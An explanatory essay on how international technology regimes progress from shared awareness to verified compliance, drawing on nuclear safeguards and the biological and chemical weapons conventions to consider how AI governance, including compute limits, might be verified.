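# How international rules for new technologies move from shared awareness to verified compliance, and where AI stands

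## The four stages and the instruments used in them

An international regime is the set of agreed principles, rules, procedures and bodies through which states govern one issue, such as the trade in nuclear material or the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Regimes for dangerous or powerful technologies usually start with a shared worry. Some develop, often decades later, inspectors or instruments that let governments check whether others are complying, while others stall before reaching that stage. Artificial intelligence (AI) is among the newest technologies for which governments are trying to build such a regime.

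The standard definition of a regime comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who in *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982) described regimes as principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actor expectations converge". A working regime therefore needs more than a written text, because governments must also expect each other to act on it. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) used this point to classify regimes in *The Study of International Regimes*. They call a regime a "dead letter" when it has written rules but expectations do not converge, as with the many truces of the Bosnian war. In a "classic" regime, such as the world trade rules or the ozone rules, behaviour mostly fits the rules. They look for three signs of this: clear violations are the exception, injured parties protest by pointing to the rules, and violators do not deny that the rules exist.

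### How to tell which stage a regime has reached

The path from worry to checked promises has four stages: awareness, policy design, oversight and verification.

In the awareness stage, states come to share a view that a technology poses a problem they must handle together. Speeches are weak evidence of this because they commit governments to little. Better evidence is that governments justify themselves when they go against the emerging view. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the example of the United States explaining why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea. Without a norm against mines, it would have had no need to explain. States have therefore reached shared awareness when those that hold a technology describe the problem in similar terms and feel they owe others a reason for ignoring it.

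Policy design means deciding what to require, forbid or limit, and for whom. It has succeeded when an outsider can compare a government's conduct with the text and tell whether the government has complied. A ban on nuclear explosions in the atmosphere meets that standard, while "States should develop AI responsibly" does not.

Oversight means that a public body supervises those bound by the rules, through reports, tests, audits or licences. A statute alone does not show that oversight exists. The regulator must also have staff and powers, and companies or laboratories must have begun to file reports or undergo tests.

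In the verification stage, one party gets evidence of another's compliance that does not depend on the other's word. Such evidence should look different if the other party has cheated. A reading from a tamper-proof instrument meets this standard, but a yearly letter of assurance does not, because a party that cheated would send the same letter.

### Oversight, verification and enforcement

People often confuse these three. Suppose two countries share a lake and agree that each will land no more than 1,000 tonnes of fish a year. Each country's fisheries ministry licenses boats, collects logbooks and weighs the catch, which is oversight. Even if the ministry does this very well, the neighbour sees only the total that the ministry chooses to publish.

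Verification begins when the neighbour can post its own observers at the docks, send in a neutral inspector or count boats from the air. The observers need to find out whether the declared catch is accurate, which specialists call correctness, and whether there is also a harbour that nobody declared, which they call completeness. Completeness tends to be harder to establish, because the observers are searching for something that may not exist.

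If they find 1,400 tonnes, whatever follows is enforcement. The neighbour might close its market to the fish, or walk out of the agreement.

For AI, the equivalent of the catch is the work of a few very large computing sites. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies train these models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and then need more chips to run the finished model for its users. The processing power for both is called compute, and it can be measured in chips, chip-hours or operations. Compute interests rule-makers because it depends on physical chips that sit in buildings and draw electricity, while a trained model is a file that someone can copy.

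CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, notes that no country has a monopoly on AI development, that the harms can cross borders, and that governments hesitate to regulate strictly on their own for fear of falling behind. Evidence about other states' AI work bears most directly on that fear, because a government that restrains its own companies gives something up at once in return for a promise. If the promise is false, its rival may gain an economic or military lead. Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* argues that states may be reluctant to join any AI agreement without reliable and timely information on compliance. It also calls for the methods of gathering that information to be secure and preserve privacy. An inspection good enough to catch cheating could also expose commercial or military secrets. When the institute, a campaigning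 and research organisation, compiled its list of governance initiatives, it found none on compliance mechanisms.

### Four instruments and their jobs

States have four main instruments for moving along this path.

A declaration is a public statement of shared views or aims that creates no legal duty. A forum is a standing or recurring meeting where states discuss an issue, with or without the power to negotiate rules. The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 are forums, and the texts they issue are declarations. A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually written by an expert body, that can be used to assess a product or organisation. A binding treaty is a written agreement that creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. Some treaties are framework conventions, which set aims and procedures and leave specific limits to later protocols.

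| Instrument | Awareness | Policy design | Oversight | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Puts a shared worry on record | States aims for later rules to fill in | Offers national regulators common principles, with no duty to adopt them | Can promise openness, but gives nobody a right to check |
| Forum | Brings governments and scientists together over the facts | Hosts the bargaining, or issues informal norms | Lets states compare and criticise each other's supervision | Gives states a place to present evidence and raise suspicions |
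| Technical standard | Supplies common terms and measurements | Turns a broad aim into a specification | Serves as the yardstick for tests, audits and licences | Fixes how to count or measure, so that both sides accept the result |
| Binding treaty | Can oblige states to share data and research | Sets limits and names those they bind | Can oblige each state to pass laws and supervise its companies | Can grant access to sites and data, and create an inspectorate |

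The forum row covers different kinds of bodies. The literature review *International AI Institutions* separates those that build scientific consensus from those that build political consensus. The usual model for the scientific kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports what researchers know and avoids telling governments what to do about it. Political clubs such as the G7 try to bring governments towards a common response, and can issue informal norms while talks on firmer rules are stalled. Many people have proposed an IPCC for AI. One objection in the review is that the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessment, and that scientists agree much less about some AI risks than about climate change. A panel set up too early might only make the disagreement more prominent.

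Of the instruments used for verification, only a treaty can give inspectors a legal right to enter a site. States can also monitor each other from outside without an agreement, for example by satellite, but this works better for observing missile silos than for finding out what a computer is calculating.

### Hard and soft law as matters of degree

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international rules on three scales that can vary independently, replacing the common split between treaties as "hard" law and everything else as "soft". Obligation is how strongly a commitment legally binds a state. Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties, such as courts or international agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make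 further rules.

Real agreements vary widely on these scales. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security in Europe, has no legal force but is moderately precise. Abbott and colleagues put technical standards in the same group as the Helsinki Final Act. A regime's position on the scales can also change over time. The ozone convention of 1985 was binding but vague, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later.

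Drafters can soften a treaty through its wording. The United Nations climate convention requires its parties to limit greenhouse gases, but lets them take into account their own national priorities and circumstances. Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 test ban that lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Declarations with no legal force can also lead to binding rules. They can shape what governments expect of each other, and the resulting practice can become customary law or be written into a binding agreement.

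Precision matters more in international rules than in domestic law. A national legislature can write "due care" into a statute because courts will work out what it means. There are far fewer international courts and agencies, so the states bound by a vague rule mostly interpret it themselves. If governments promised to develop AI "safely" and no outside body interpreted that promise, each government would judge its own compliance.

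But a precise rule is not necessarily strict. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 would not change their behavior, but an instruction to "drive slowly" might well slow them down. An AI treaty could have the same defect if it set an exact compute limit above what anyone planned to use.

Hard law is not necessarily effective. To let researchers investigate whether legalisation improves compliance, Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of it. They also declined to call harder law better, since looser arrangements may suit governments whose interests differ widely.

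### Other accounts of the same path

The most familiar alternative to the four stages is the policy cycle, which students of government use for domestic policy. A University of Auckland guide traces it to seven stages that Harold Lasswell set out in 1956. CeSIA applies a five-step version to international policy: agenda setting, policy formulation, decision making, implementation and evaluation. The four stages do not include the last step, evaluation. Verification can establish that states obey a rule, but not whether obeying it did any good. A perfectly verified limit on compute could fail to make AI safer, for example if developers learned to get the same capability from fewer chips.

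The cycle has many critics. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Assessing the Stages Model* notes that its originators meant it to describe policymaking rather than explain it, and that it has encouraged fragmented research. Public Policy Design's *What does policymaking look like* (2023), a post on a British government blog, considers it undesirable to use one picture to show both what policymakers need to do and what they would like to do. Even APS Academy's *Policy cycle* (2022), which teaches the cycle to Australian civil servants, allows for shortcuts. It gives the example of the national budget, where tight deadlines lead departments to merge some stages and cut others short.

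In *Creating Regimes* (1998), Oran Young built a stage model specifically for international regimes. It divides their formation into agenda formation, negotiation and operationalisation, which means turning a paper agreement into functioning practice. Each stage has its own politics. Levy and colleagues, including Young, found that people with ideas matter most while an issue is getting onto the agenda, and deal-makers matter most once bargaining starts. Threats are much less useful during operationalisation. On problems such as air pollution and deforestation, powerful states sometimes got further by helping weaker ones build the capacity to comply. Levy and colleagues also say that it is not uncommon for two decades or more to pass between an issue's arrival on the agenda and an agreement.

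Finnemore and Sikkink describe the stages of a norm rather than those of an agreement. In their "life cycle", campaigners first persuade some states to adopt a new standard of behaviour. At a tipping point the norm "cascades", as other states adopt it to conform, to gain legitimacy or to think well of themselves. Finally, states internalise the norm and stop debating it. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. By May 1997, 60 states supported the campaign against land mines, and by that December more than 120 had backed a treaty.

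This explains why latecomers join without domestic pressure, which the other models do not. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that they have no theory of why the tipping point falls where it does. They also warn against looking only at the number of states that have joined, because some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The United States, Russia and China opposed the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, yet both bans spread quickly. Petrova argues that new norms can take off because of such opposition as well as despite it. This may not apply to AI, because a treaty on frontier models that left out the countries with most of the chips would leave very little to verify.

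Verification is not a separate stage in any of these models. Young's comes closest, since operationalisation can include setting up bodies to review how states carry out the rules. The four-stage scheme separates it because a regime can have a finished treaty and active national regulators but no way for states to check each other's compliance.

The stages also do not always occur in order. They overlap when negotiators design inspections while still arguing over what to limit. States can skip a stage. Finnemore and Sikkink note that women's suffrage cascaded in similar ways in Latin America, which had a regional body for women's issues from 1928, and in parts of the world with no comparable institution. Regimes can also return to an earlier stage. Levy and colleagues observed that attempts to put an agreement into practice often reopen provisions that the parties had already accepted. Outside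 events can disrupt the sequence too. The First World War halted talks on governing the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard for six years, and the regime that emerged in 1920 looked nothing like the proposals of 1914.

An issue may also be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies and agreements with no single one in charge. The regime complex for climate change includes treaties, the IPCC, development banks, funds and networks of cities. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected the same for AI, on the grounds that the problems are too varied and the politics too difficult for one institution. Different groups of states can then work on different problems without waiting for a universal treaty. AI may therefore be at several stages at once, since one strand might have working audits while another has only a declaration.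 The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and forum shopping, in which a government unhappy with one body turns to another or sets up a rival. The paper saw that danger particularly between the United States and China, and cited cyberspace as a warning because discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

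## Nuclear safeguards, 1945 to 1997

Nuclear energy has been through all four stages, although the first attempt failed at policy design. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the world's dangerous nuclear plants, and the Soviet Union refused. Under the more modest system that governments later built, countries keep their own reactors and fuel plants, declare what is in them, and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency calls these measures safeguards.

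### The Baruch Plan

Some scientists saw the need for international control before the first bomb was built. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for such control between July 1944 and June 1946, the first by the physicist Niels Bohr. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, wrote that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, they thought only international agreements could provide security after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

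In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. A board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal did most of the committee's work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of the result. The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to guess what the government meant to do next.

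The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all fissile material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the scheme as leaving governments only the peaceful uses. Cheating would become much easier to recognise, because the discovery of any national enrichment plant would prove a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. According to a short history from Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant, the IAEA now relies on the methods the consultants rejected.

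The foreword to the US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) repeats the consultants' description of the report as "a place to begin". President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added fixed penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Each of the council's five permanent members can normally veto its decisions. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most UN votes in 1946, so the veto was its main protection there.

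The two governments also disagreed about who should go first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory while its rival still had a monopoly. A few days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning the weapons and destroying the existing ones before working out the controls, which would have required the United States to disarm on a promise that nobody could check. At the end of 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

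It is hard to know whether better terms would have won Soviet agreement. Baruch's position on the veto made it easy for the Soviet Union to refuse, but Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and had little reason to stop it.

### Reactors in return for inspection

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower made the next proposal, which was less demanding and gave countries a reason to accept. An international agency would spread the civilian benefits of nuclear energy, and recipients of its help would accept checks on how they used it. That agency, the IAEA, came into being in July 1957.

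The IAEA's board approved its first safeguards document in January 1961, covering only reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms, coverage expanded to larger reactors in 1964, reprocessing plants (which extract plutonium from used fuel) in 1966, and plants that convert and fabricate fuel in 1968. Like technical standards, these documents took legal effect only when a country and the agency wrote them into an agreement.

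The early agreements covered particular items, such as an imported reactor, so a country could admit inspectors to that reactor and build another that they never saw. The agreements also prohibited military use without making clear whether a peaceful nuclear explosion was allowed. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. Since 1975, the agreements have explicitly ruled out nuclear explosives of any kind.

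The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 closed the larger gap for the countries that joined it. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted that. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards, but keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

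The treaty created the duty to accept inspection but left the details for later. In April 1971, the IAEA's board approved a standard text, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It became the model for "comprehensive" agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities. A country may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use the treaty does not forbid, such as fuelling a submarine.

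Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The five nuclear-weapon states therefore volunteered some of their civilian plants for safeguards, though the treaty does not require them to. INFCIRC/153 also limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" inside declared plants. This limit protected commercial secrets but became a serious weakness twenty years later.

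### From declaration to inspection

Each government with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must run a national system of accounting for nuclear material, so international verification depends on a form of national oversight. The government sends the agency the design of each plant, including its layout and how material moves through it. Together they divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Operators record each batch and periodically take a physical inventory.

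Inspectors then check the plant's records against the reports the government sent to the IAEA and against the nuclear material in the plant. They count and weigh containers, measure the radiation coming from them, and take small samples for laboratory analysis.

Inspectors rarely measure everything. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives two standard targets for the chance of detecting a diversion through accounting checks, 90 percent for "high" and 20 percent for "low". In a store with 100 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, someone who wanted 8 kg would have to empty at least four cans. Inspectors who choose cans at random need to measure 44 of them to have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the four, but only six for a 20 percent chance. This assumes they recognise an empty or fake can when they measure it.

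Seals and cameras keep inspectors' measurements valid between visits. If inspectors measure a can, seal it and find the seal intact three months later, they do not have to measure it again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If a camera fails, inspectors may have to establish the inventory again. Seals and cameras also protect against some of the concealment methods on the agency's list, such as borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection or replacing real fuel with dummy fuel.

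Finally, analysts look for contradictions between what the state reported, what inspectors collected, and outside information such as news reports and scientific papers (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). The agency can raise a question without finding that material is missing, and it also treats a broken seal or a refusal to admit inspectors as a possible anomaly.

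### How much, and how soon

The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The figure, which allows for losses during manufacture, is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235.

The agency must also find a diversion in time for governments to react. Its timeliness goals are based roughly on how long a country would need to turn each material into metal bomb components.

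| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure chemical compounds | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

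These goals apply to a state that the agency has not cleared of hidden nuclear work, and they are not always strict. If a country had already built and tested everything else it needed, it could take plutonium metal the day after an inspection and finish components about three weeks before the next monthly check.

### Why accounting is not enough

The central calculation in nuclear accounting is the balance for "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

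MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the staff measure 517 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

Fuel at a power reactor comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Any other figure needs an explanation, even if the cause is only a clerical mistake. Material is harder to account for at plants that handle powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the inside of pipes. Their MUF is almost never exactly zero, even when nobody has taken anything.

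This problem is worse at larger plants. The agency expects a measurement error of 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. For a large plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate, that error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The 80 kg is a standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, so a thief could hide more than that. If the errors follow a bell curve and the agency tolerates a false alarm 5 percent of the time, the usual ceiling in its 2001 glossary, the alarm goes off when the MUF passes about 132 kg. Removing 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6 percent, and removing 80 kg would raise it to 26 percent. The chance reaches 90 percent only when the loss is about 234 kg, enough for 29 bombs by the agency's measure.

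More frequent balances help. In one month the plant would handle about 667 kg, and a 1 percent error would be less than 7 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would be easier to notice. Slow theft would still be difficult to detect. If each month's errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 23 kg over the year. But a badly calibrated instrument can be wrong in the same direction every month, and the errors then add up to 80 kg.

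Better scales would not fully solve this, so INFCIRC/153 pairs accounting with seals and cameras. A camera that covers every exit works whether the plant processed 8 kg or 8,000 kg, but only if inspectors know that the plant exists and where all its exits are.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and accounted for the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. They reported nothing missing.

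After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA far wider rights than its ordinary agreement allowed, including access to undeclared sites. Within months, inspectors uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium by several methods and work on weapon design. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near those the inspectors had been visiting. At one site in June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

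The accounting had worked as designed. The declared fuel was where Iraq said it was, so the declaration was correct but far from complete. Because the secret programme had little to do with the declared fuel, more frequent inspections at the same strategic points would probably have missed it too.

Checking that declarations were correct still mattered, because a country with hidden plants can get to a bomb sooner by feeding declared material into them. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

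Whether the IAEA lacked legal power or had failed to use it is a matter of emphasis. INFCIRC/153 already gave it the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards applied to *all* nuclear material in peaceful use, and allowed for special inspections, but the agency had concentrated on declared plants. The Iraqi case made this practice indefensible, and governments that had resisted more intrusive inspection found it harder to object. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as a dividing line in the development of safeguards.

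### The Additional Protocol

Some changes needed no new treaty. In 1992 the IAEA's board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Under the earlier rule they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a review of how to check whether states' declarations were correct and complete. The agency separated the measures that existing agreements already allowed from those that needed new consent from states.

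Environmental sampling was in the first group. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment and reprocessing leave traces that are very hard to clean up, so a sample can reveal work missing from the accounting records. Inspectors could take samples wherever they already had access.

The board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors get "complementary access" to check these declarations, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The declaration and access rules both address what happened at Tuwaitha. The state can still protect commercial secrets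 and other sensitive information during a visit.

The broader declarations give a cheating state more ways to contradict itself. A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium, equipment and trained staff. The state would have to omit all of these from its declarations and hope that no export record, scientific paper or dust sample revealed them.

For a state with both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. States with this conclusion may get fewer routine inspections at some plants, which gives them a reason to cooperate. The agency bases the conclusion on finding no sign of diversion or secret work in all the information it has, which cannot prove that none exists.

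The protocol is also voluntary. According to Hiroshima for Peace, in the early 2020s the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 72 states and was still evaluating 60 others that had the protocol. Another 45 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. For those states, the IAEA could conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use, and it could have concluded the same about Iraq in 1990.

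### Countries outside the system

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. They accept safeguards only on particular items. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's findings for 2024, which cover only those items in the three countries. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states can withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of their voluntary offers.

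North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and the country declared that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium. The IAEA's laboratory results suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993, the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the NPT.

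This was a success for the new approach to verification, four years before the Additional Protocol, but it did not stop the programme. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it was due to take effect, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006. Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, so a state can build up a civilian nuclear industry inside the treaty and keep it after leaving.

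### Inspections in Iran

Iran remains in the NPT, but inspectors cannot see most of what they need to. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the finding to Iran's lack of cooperation with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants the same month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law its parliament passed, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

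By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of Iran's undamaged sites, but renewed war stopped all fieldwork again in February 2026. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the board in June that inspectors had resumed work only at the Bushehr power station. The agency could not carry out its safeguards duties anywhere else in the country (IAEA, 2026).

The main worry is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month but have not seen it since June 2025. They also cannot confirm that Iran has declared all its nuclear material and facilities. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the bombing, and inspectors had to cancel a visit on the day the strikes began. As the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN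 nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

Iran argues that safe access to bombed buildings is impossible and that it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further strikes. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Grossi replies that there is no technical obstacle and that access is a legal obligation. The threat of attack does not cancel that obligation, but it weakens the incentive to comply. Inspection requires a state to reveal where its nuclear material is, and a state that expects air strikes has a reason to hide it whether or not it wants a bomb.

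On September 9, 2026, the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. It had last done so in 2006, when the council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. Russia and China voted against the new referral and can veto any penalty, a power Baruch wanted to remove from nuclear enforcement in 1946. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore describes action as unlikely.

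The board met again in November. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Grossi told members that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

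## Weapons treaties with and without inspection, 1963 to 2026

The IAEA's inspectors check compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Two later treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each ban a whole class of weapon for every member. The biological convention has no inspectors, while the chemical convention lets members demand an inspection almost anywhere on each other's territory.

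### The biological convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. The ban has to depend on purpose, because a laboratory may need live anthrax to develop a vaccine. The treaty does not require members to declare their laboratories or let inspectors in. A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused government may hold a veto.

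Diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together until 1968, when Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons first. Most governments assumed a chemical ban would need inspectors, and the Soviet Union would not admit them. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which his advisers thought added little to a nuclear arsenal. The United States was already giving up these weapons, so it seemed to lose nothing by accepting a treaty without inspections.

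The Soviet Union committed the largest known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention by expanding its weapons programme after signing the treaty in 1972. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States did not believe them but had no right to inspect the site, and the dispute lasted until President Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992. The treaty's procedures contributed almost nothing to exposing the programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989.

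In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The group assessed 21 measures, from reading scientific journals to auditing production records and taking samples on site. It considered what each measure could detect, whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, and how far it would expose commercial secrets. In 1993 the group reported that no measure was enough by itself but that combinations, such as declarations backed by inspections, could be useful, though it did not promise that inspectors would catch cheating.

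Talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman's draft ran to about 210 pages and provided for compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the visits would not stop a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and drug companies' secrets at risk. Their doubt about detection was reasonable, since the institutes of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, also did genuine medical work that they could have shown to visitors. But the talks then collapsed, which left the convention with no visits at all.

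Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created a working group to strengthen it. The group's last scheduled session opens on December 7, 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report by late August. That figure makes success look closer than it is, because the group works by consensus, Iran and Russia have raised objections, and agreement on individual paragraphs binds nobody if the whole report fails. On verification, delegates were mainly deciding what a further working group would discuss, and the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

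Export controls are another obstacle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse a sale. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

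CBW Events gives the convention a major share of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. The size of that share is hard to judge, because many armed forces also found these weapons slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their own troops.

### How chemical inspection works

The chemical convention also defines banned weapons by their purpose, so a new nerve agent is illegal even if it is on no list. But it adds an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which began work in 1997. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and destroy both while inspectors watch. As with nuclear safeguards, the international checks rely on national oversight. Each member must make violations a crime under its own law and set up a national authority, which collects required reports from chemical companies.

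The treaty sorts the chemicals that most concern it into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them.

| Schedule | Examples | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, mustard gas | Nearly all production; no country may hold more than 1 tonne in total | All declared sites |
| 2: some industrial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks | Above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year |
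| 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |

A company that makes 500 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics must declare it, and inspectors may visit at five days' notice. They have up to 24 hours to check whether the plant and its records match the declaration. Sites that handle large amounts of thiodiglycol get 48 hours' notice, and the visit can last four days. Inspectors also visit some factories that make unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment might be suitable for making weapons.

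Routine visits go only to declared sites, the limitation that had made nuclear safeguards fail in Iraq. The drafters therefore added the challenge inspection, which any member can request at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government may not refuse, and it can get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of the request. During the inspection, the host can cover equipment or limit inspectors to rooms chosen at random, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in some other way.

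No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has accused several of cheating. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it risks a challenge in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim that they have cleared it. Defenders say the procedure may deter cheating even if no one uses it, but that deterrent weakens the longer it goes unused.

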